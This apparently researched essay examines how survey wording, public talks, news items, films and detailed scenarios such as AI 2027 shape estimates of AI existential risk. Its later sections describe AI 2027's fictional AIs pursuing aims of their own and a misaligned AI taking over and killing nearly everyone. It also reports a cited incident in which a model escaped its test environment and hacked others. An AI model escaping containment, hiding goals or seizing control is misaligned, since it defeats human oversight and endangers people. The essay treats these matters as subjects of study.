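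Surveys can also give very different impressions of people's concerns depending on whether respondents see a list of dangers. In the 2024 survey, 46% of researchers said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, though 83% said the same of AI spreading false information. Portfolio contrasts this with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The results are compatible because a person can think several dangers deserve substantial concern but can have only one main concern. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, whereas a list reminds people of dangers they might have left out.

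Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, objected that its questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such vague notions drew attention from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. Naming a mechanism would make the question clearer but would not necessarily lower the estimates, since the question about control came closest to naming one and drew the highest estimates.

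### Do people who think more about the risk see more of it?

In the 2024 preprint, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought about them little or very little gave 5%. This result is safer than the preprint's larger contrast, in which 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The preprint also reports a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among those who had thought more, which can't be right if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

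That difference has at least three possible explanations. People may have learned good arguments for the risk that others have not heard. They may also have spent more time imagining catastrophe, which could raise their estimates, as imagining a Carter victory did for Carroll's students. Or they may have become worried first and then started reading and thinking about the subject. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, which would produce the same difference even if thinking about AI never changed anyone's mind.

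A study that follows people over time could distinguish between these explanations, but a single survey can't. If people who are already worried choose to study the subject, their estimates should be high before they start. If people change their estimates because of the arguments they learn, a sound objection should lower those estimates about as readily as a sound argument raises them. If imagining outcomes changes their estimates, working through a safe future in detail should lower them, even without new facts.

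Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the general one from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Any of these changes could have raised the answers, but they are unlikely to account for most of the tenfold difference, because the audience was interested enough in the subject to come.

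*Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk. A commenter observed that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates for somewhat similar questions. People who specialise in a risk may know more about it, but those who thought it negligible are less likely to have entered the field.

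### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, compared the forecasts of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on existential risk in general. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments on other subjects.

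Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams within their own group, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain why one estimate was about eight times the other, though it could have made both too high or too low.

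The tournament's definition also makes its figures hard to compare with those from AI Impacts. Billions of people living under the permanent control of machines would count as severe disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey but not as extinction in the tournament. The survey's general question also had no deadline. An AI expert could therefore consistently answer 3% in the tournament and 5% in the survey.

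The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which a panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that caused large enough losses would qualify even if it killed nobody.

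IDM sets these results beside the tournament AI experts' estimate of about 3% for extinction. The two groups estimated the chances of very different events, but a reader could easily conclude from the comparison that experts had become far more pessimistic since 2022.

Dividing the danger into 24 kinds may also have raised the estimates. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but we could learn whether the panel would accept anything close to 85% only by asking about the total separately.

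### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested how question format affects the public's answers. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked (six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million). The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other improbable events.

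This is far too large to be careless rounding. Suppose someone thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely. Asked for a percentage, he may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero and he means "small". If he then sees that a rare accident has odds of one in several hundred thousand, he may realise that 1% is thousands of times greater and choose a number closer to what he meant. In that case, the examples have improved his answer.

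Showing a forecaster a list of events with tiny odds could also mislead him, because it suggests that the right answer is tiny too. Insurers and statisticians can calculate the odds of rare accidents from records of many cases, but there are no such records for extinction from AI. He can't infer how likely AI is to kill people from how rarely lightning does. A fairer test would include examples ranging from events as likely as a coin landing heads to events rarer than one in a billion.

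The experiment therefore shows that many people do not have a stable number in mind, but it does not show which of their answers is closer to the truth. A poll that puts the public's estimate at 2% or 5% may reflect little more than the belief that AI could conceivably cause extinction.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might influence researchers to some extent, but think that expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. They also argue that further examples of risks would be unlikely to produce radically lower estimates, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher ones. That argument is weak, because a person can think about AI for years without comparing her estimate with the odds of other rare events, and because worried people may choose to think more about the subject.

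The superforecasters provide some better evidence, because they had long practice with small probabilities and were willing to use fractions of a percent. Their median was still 0.38%, or about one in 260, so people who are used to such numbers do not necessarily arrive at one in many millions.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

A survey can also put a short scenario into the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of a standing group of experts. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. With rapid progress, it can write novels worthy of a major prize, do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cancer cures by itself. Moderate progress lies between the two.

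The description of rapid progress is vivid, and taken literally it is a conjunction, since every ability on the list would have to arrive by the same date. The panel avoids part of this problem by considering which scenario will be the closest match to what happens. But two experts who expect the same abilities could choose different scenarios. If AI outperforms every software engineer but writes dull novels and cures no diseases, one expert might call the progress rapid because software matters most to her, and the other might call it moderate.

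The experts also estimate what share of the panel will choose each scenario, and this estimate is easy to mistake for the scenario's probability. An expert could answer 25% because she expects a quarter of her colleagues to choose rapid progress, or because she thinks there is one chance in four that all of them will. Both are reasonable ways to answer, but she is giving rapid progress a 25% chance only in the second case.

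*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts conditional on scenarios from 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economists and AI experts expected major progress in AI but economic growth similar to today's. When asked to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and about 10 million fewer jobs.

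These forecasts differ because the questions differ, which is not a bias. But a careless report could drop the condition from "10 million fewer jobs if progress is extremely rapid" and present the rest as a prediction. The conditional forecasts also showed why forecasters disagreed, which a single question would have hidden. Disagreement about how capable AI will become accounted for only 5.2% of the variance (a measure of how spread out the forecasts were). Most of the disagreement was about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

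### How much of a published number is wording?

When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, changing the wording of a question could roughly double their estimate of risk or of the number of years until machines can do every task. Asking about occupations instead of tasks could nearly quadruple the number of years. A headline figure of a 5% chance of extinction could therefore have been 10% if the survey had asked about control. It could also have been 16% if the headline had used the mean of the same answers instead of the median, a choice unrelated to the question's wording.

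Comparisons over time are more reliable when the wording stays the same, but the choice of median or mean still matters. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question about extinction doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. The median could have jumped from one round number to the next because many researchers changed their answers slightly, or because the survey drew a slightly different group. The forecast date for machines doing every task has moved in the same direction in each survey since 2016, under the same definition, so the question's wording is unlikely to explain that trend.

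The effect of wording could be larger than a factor of two. AI Impacts compared similar versions of the catastrophe question, all of which let researchers answer with any percentage. Its surveys did not include the change that moved the public's answers most, so they can't rule out that researchers' estimates would fall much further if they first saw the odds of other rare events. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning AI researchers to answer in percentages or in odds, with or without a wide range of examples.

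## What do talks, films and headlines about AI do to people's beliefs?

A talk or a news item about AI catastrophe can raise people's estimates of the risk in an hour or less. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of how they are presented. People who read about extinction don't consistently become less concerned about the harms AI already causes. Extinction seems to be a poor theme for getting people to act. There is less evidence on the effects of films.

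### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spent 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. People could take the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

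Among the 89 people whose answers to both surveys were matched, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The rise may be much less than 20 points, since someone who went from 59% to 61% would also have changed range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

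People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and eight didn't move. If each of those two had been equally likely to move up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would move down. The trend across the other groups is much better supported, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just been surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look more changeable than they were.

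### Argument or presentation?

Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who took the survey twice without hearing the talk. An hour is too short for outside news to explain the change, so something about the evening probably caused it. It could have been the arguments, Soares's delivery, or an hour spent thinking about extinction. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although anonymity makes this less likely. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them skipped the second because the talk annoyed them, the results for the 89 who answered both would overstate its effect.

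Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator, so both had an interest in the event's success. They reported their results in detail and acknowledged most of these limitations, but some of their interpretations are generous. For example, they treated a rise in average confidence from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and of 0.80 among people with little prior familiarity, as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But people also become more confident in an outcome after merely imagining or explaining it, so greater confidence doesn't show that they had learned anything.

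The difference between newcomers and experts is just as ambiguous. Newcomers should change their beliefs more even if everyone responds sensibly, because experts have already taken the arguments into account. But newcomers also have fewer objections ready, so a good speaker may sway them more with a weak argument.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning newcomers to three groups. The first would hear the original talk, the second would read the same arguments in plain prose, and the third would hear an equally skilled speaker argue that people will keep control of AI. Any difference in beliefs between the first two groups would be an effect of presentation, and the third group's beliefs would show how far a good speaker could move people the other way.

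*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety arguments were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The Harvard audience, by contrast, had chosen to come, and its newcomers started with estimates about as high as everyone else's. Sceptical newcomers might have changed their estimates much more, or not at all.

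### News articles and videos

A Dutch and American study found a similar change with news items. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video, then answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the group's *Paper summary*.

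The rise of 6.8 percentage points is close to the one at Harvard, but it implies a larger change of mind because the participants started lower. If each average were one person's estimate, Bayes' rule would require evidence that multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for the news items and 1.3 for the Harvard event. The news study had no control group either, so it can't show how much of the rise the items' content justified.

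Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The videos and articles differed in more than vividness, so vividness may not explain the whole difference. One of the most effective clips, from CNN, featured Stephen Hawking, and a reader who looked through the items thought longer ones tended to have larger effects. In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, a Fox News item raised average concern by 0.9 points as an article and 0.7 points as a video.

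A more controlled comparison also found little advantage for video. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026), a preprint, compared an AI-generated video with long text, the same kind of text with pictures, and a short written description. The video had less effect than the researchers expected. Laboratory studies have likewise found that vivid presentation has only a small and unreliable effect when the information stays the same.

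### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from biased decisions, false information and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their predictions in advance, which made it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

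Participants in the experiments were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. The experiments therefore test the effect of subject matter better than the before-and-after studies do, but they don't test the effect of vividness, because all the headlines and introductions were written in a similar style.

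Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The existential-risk headlines had these effects:

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Statistically clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
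| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions, and dozens of tests will produce some apparent effects by chance. Only the effect on AI's capability to cause existential harm held up in more than one experiment, and it was clear only on the five-point scale.

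The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, since it suggests that people who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect, so the fall may have been due to chance. However, people in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and seeing the full list may have reminded them why the immediate harms matter.

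The rise in capability ratings doesn't show that readers thought extinction was more likely, because they were asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A reader could give a higher answer because AI now seems more powerful, even if she thinks people will keep it under control. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions in the later experiments.

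In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. A ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much worse extinction would be than a wave of false news, so equal ratings don't mean people think the two are equally bad.

People could also rate every harm highly, because a high rating for one didn't limit the ratings they could give the others. Newspaper editors and legislators, by contrast, have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals. But it leaves open whether existential risk displaces other subjects in institutions, including those that set regulations and fund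 research.

### Charismatic threats

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, by the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), explains how distraction might work. The sociologist Max Weber called leaders charismatic if their followers treated them as having exceptional or even supernatural powers, and Agar and Vilaça apply this idea to dangers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more concern than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered.

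Agar and Vilaça distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic causes of worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a study showing that a fungus has begun to infect mammals. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence, as a television series about a fungal pandemic might. Agar and Vilaça think that ChatGPT's abilities gave people some reason to worry more about superintelligence, but that films caused part of the increase in worry.

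A scenario effect is similar to an extrinsic cause, except that it covers probabilities and priorities as well as worry. Distinguishing extrinsic causes is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much. Agar and Vilaça say they don't estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is or how much worry it deserves. An unscientific film might bring someone who worried too little closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça allow that *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done some good by making the danger of climate change more charismatic, although climate scientists don't take its sudden ice age seriously. Skynet could have done the same for the danger of AI.

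Their argument also depends on worry being limited, an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber. She proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that greater concern about one danger leaves less for others. Fear of Skynet could then reduce concern about climate change, or about AI's effects on jobs and its use of electricity. Agar and Vilaça note that more than eight billion people can share humanity's worries. This weakens the claim that Skynet distracts from other dangers, because one person can fear superintelligence while another worries about the climate.

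### Worry and attention during COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to test the finite pool, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry at the same time. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, used surveys, Twitter and news coverage to track worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. They compared COVID-19 with climate change, terrorism, economic problems and other threats. As worry and attention shifted towards COVID-19, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, and this was only partly because they saw the two as related.

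Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, found much the same in Britain. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three showed no clear change. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% of people said climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% said the opposite.

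Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%, but people still thought the issue was serious.

There are two reasons for caution. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the surveys and may have added about as much worry as the pandemic took away. Climate change was also familiar, and many people had settled views on it. Earlier research had found that concern about it fell after the 2008 recession, but Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about newer problems, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, may be easier to displace.

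These studies weaken the argument that fear of superintelligence makes people worry less about other problems. People may still read and talk less about biased algorithms, even if they remain just as concerned about them. Hoes and Gilardi didn't find consistent evidence of distraction, but they measured concern immediately after people read a few headlines, so they could easily have missed a gradual change in what people discuss.

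### Killer robots and other fiction

Bostrom's account of good-story bias and Agar and Vilaça's argument both depend on the assumption that films affect what people believe about real dangers. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this assumption in an experiment about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction.

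Young and Carpenter explained at Good Authority, a political science website, that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several hit films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Some of the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect across the whole sample.

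People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The films may not have caused the first difference, because people chose whether to watch them, and those who did may differ from others in other ways, such as having thought more about robots. The reminder was assigned at random, so its effect on heavy viewers is better evidence, but that effect appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common.

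The experiment tested whether reminding people of films changes their support for a kind of weapon. It didn't test whether watching the films had changed their beliefs, or measure how likely they thought robots were to turn against people. Almost every American adult has come across the *Terminator* story in some form, so there is no obvious group that it could not have influenced. If decades of films had made everyone somewhat more afraid of machines, Young and Carpenter would still have found no difference between the two halves of their sample.

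The result still counts against the idea that a frightening label easily changes opinions. In an earlier test, Carpenter had also found that calling the weapons killer robots didn't make people more opposed to them. Information about their purpose seems to matter more. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) describes an experiment in which support rose when the researcher presented the weapons as more necessary. That may be reasonable, because whether an army should have a weapon depends partly on whether it needs it.

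In one of the few experiments to use a whole film, the psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some participants a film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. These are measures of how meaningful and familiar the technology seemed, not how dangerous. Greater familiarity could make people more or less afraid of robots, depending on the story.

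Fiction may also affect people differently from a headline because they are less inclined to argue with it. Jones and Paris (2018) make this point about stories with political themes in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. A viewer wondering whether the heroes will escape has little reason to ask how Skynet got control of the missiles. To find out whether this affects forecasts, researchers would need to show people a film, wait several weeks, and then ask for probabilities as well as attitudes.

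### One victim or many

The closest test of vividness in messages about AI uses short stories rather than films. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises the study, which Tabi Ward led as her honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story about a harm caused by AI. Some stories followed an individual victim, and others described the number of people affected. Concern rose after every story, but more after those about individuals. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained their larger effect.

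Participants read different versions, so the finding that individual victims caused more concern avoids the weakness of a simple before-and-after comparison. It is less certain that vividness explains the finding, because Ward and her colleagues varied the kind of victim, not vividness itself, and people may rate a story as more vivid because it worries them. The study also measured concern, not perceived probability.

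The result is also hard to apply to extinction, which has no single victim to set apart from everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post doubted that the result would carry over and thought that making such a catastrophe too specific could backfire. Some participants in the As-If Machine experiments reacted this way, objecting to details they found unrealistic.

Fear may affect some responses more than others. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment at the University of Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and the credibility of the message most influenced how much risk people perceived. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it. Roniger, who ran the experiment for her master's degree, found it hard to draw firm recommendations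 from this one study. Still, the pattern makes sense, since someone who believes a disaster is likely and unavoidable has little reason to support a law against it.

### Does extinction engage people?

Many Americans say they believe AI is dangerous but don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If films like *The Terminator* made the public worry too much about AI, more people would probably name it as a top issue. Some of the 27% may think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have agreed with a statement they had hardly thought about.

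The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for stronger AI regulation, tested which subjects might move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages and were asked to think about actions such as signing a petition, then choose the most and least compelling message. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

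People had to choose a best and a worst message each time, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have persuaded them. Extinction was less compelling than the other themes, but it may still have had an effect. The test also measured what people said would motivate them, not what they believed or later did. Three messages are very few to represent a theme. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and one or two badly written messages could have done the same for extinction.

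Trippenbach and colleagues are open about having already argued that campaigns should concentrate on everyday harms. They also wrote the messages themselves, so an independent test with messages from several camps would be more convincing. However, they take existential risk seriously and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unimportant.

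They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and think it could do so because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. On this view, a film is more effective when it reminds viewers of something real than when they know the danger only from the film.

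For the same reason, they recommend using the availability heuristic in campaigns. They point to news coverage of teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and argue that such stories can draw attention to AI "regardless of how common they may be". If the campaign worked, it might lead to the opposite of what Agar and Vilaça fear, with people overestimating present harms that have identifiable victims and continuing to neglect both catastrophe and harms that are hard to picture.

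More recent focus groups suggest that a message can connect the two. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence worked with all of these groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others in the Hugging Face incident, and only then turned to future catastrophe.

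Focus groups can't show how many voters would respond this way, and people's reactions to a message are not estimates of risk. But the order is worth testing in a larger experiment. A real escape is an easily remembered example, but it is also evidence about what AI systems can do, so it would justify some increase in listeners' risk estimates.

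## What does AI 2027 show about detailed scenarios?

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters released AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They have since graded its early chapters and found that events have followed them fairly closely, but more slowly. Many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction, although both main forecasters thought at the time that a later date was more likely than not. The story reached a very large audience, but the forecasters have only impressions of how it changed people's forecasts.

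### How the authors wrote it

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027 its systems come close to automating all coding, and China steals one of them. The systems then help build better successors, and OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AIs have aims of their own. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

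Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, led AI 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained its purpose in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. He thought people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. He expected a concrete story to give critics particular events to dispute and to feel more pressing than an abstract argument. The team therefore chose the format partly for its concreteness, which can also produce scenario effects.

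In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun how the team wrote AI 2027. They worked one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024. For 2025 and 2026, they mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warned in the text (part of which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum) that everything after 2026 was much less certain, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. When they reached 2027, they paused to run war games, in which people act out how governments and companies might respond to events. More than 100 people commented on a draft, including think-tank staff and congressional aides.

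In one war game, the players had superhuman AI build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's good faith, which made a treaty possible. But the president also used the detector to check who was loyal to him, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team had not thought of this before, and they probably would not have found it by extending a trend.

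Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gave the example of very strange events that have a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, but the chance of at least one in three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). The team tried to keep each event plausible while leaving room for surprises, and Lifland now thinks they probably included too few.

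Writing a detailed story also forced the authors to pick options they thought unlikely. As Lifland remembers it, they gave the AI's exact aims only a 10% or 20% chance. The extinction in the race ending, the story's most memorable event, was a similar choice. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking over below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.

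AI 2027's writers thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown. They wrote the slowdown to work out what success would require, and because a single ending might make them look more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a version in which people slowed AI down long enough to be confident it was safe, but they couldn't make the politics realistic. The politics may really be that difficult. The writers may also have underrated an outcome because they struggled to picture it, like the students in Sherman and colleagues' study who found it hard to imagine catching an invented disease.

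### Why Kokotajlo says it isn't fiction

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to predict what would happen. He had seen the difference at an earlier scenario workshop, where some people described a day in a character's life while he wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, but according to Kokotajlo, the events remained the team's best guess.

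This division of labour answers part of Bostrom's worry about good stories, because the authors chose the events for their plausibility and only then asked someone to make them gripping. But the good-story bias can still affect which scenarios reach an audience. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting contributed a great deal to the story's success. If he is right, an equally careful but duller account of a different future would have reached far fewer people, and readers would still have got a distorted sense of which futures forecasters take seriously.

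### The most likely year and the median year

AI 2027 is close to what forecasters call a modal scenario, the single course of events that an author thinks most likely. Its date can be earlier than the author's median, which is the date by which she gives the event an even chance. Suppose a forecaster is estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The authors of AI 2027 use this term for AI that is better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task. She makes one forecast, and revises it after a year of slow progress:

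| AGI arrives in | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 2027 | 18% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 12% |
| 2029 | 11% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7% | 8% |
| 2031 | 5% | 6% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 37% | 45% |

In the first forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year. But the probabilities add up to only 26% by the end of 2027, and don't pass 50% until 2029, which is her median. Forecasts of AGI often have this shape because it can't arrive before today but could take many decades.

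After the revision, her median is 2031, two years later than before, and her most likely year is still 2027. A reporter who compared the old most likely year with the new median would wrongly say that she had delayed her forecast by four years.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' organisation set out the history of their medians for AGI in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026):

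| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's median moved earlier by seven years while the team was writing. Koehler's account of imagination would predict this, because Lifland spent more than a year working out a future in which AGI came early. But Kokotajlo worked on the same story, and his median moved later by a year. Their medians were 11 years apart at the start and three years apart at publication, so the two forecasters may have influenced each other. Lifland attributes his change partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and partly to test results and an early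 version of the team's timeline model.

The date in AI 2027 partly reflects an earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began, but it had moved later by the time they finished. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. A detailed scenario is harder to update than a single number because the writer has to rework the events tied to particular dates, such as a theft, a vote and a treaty.

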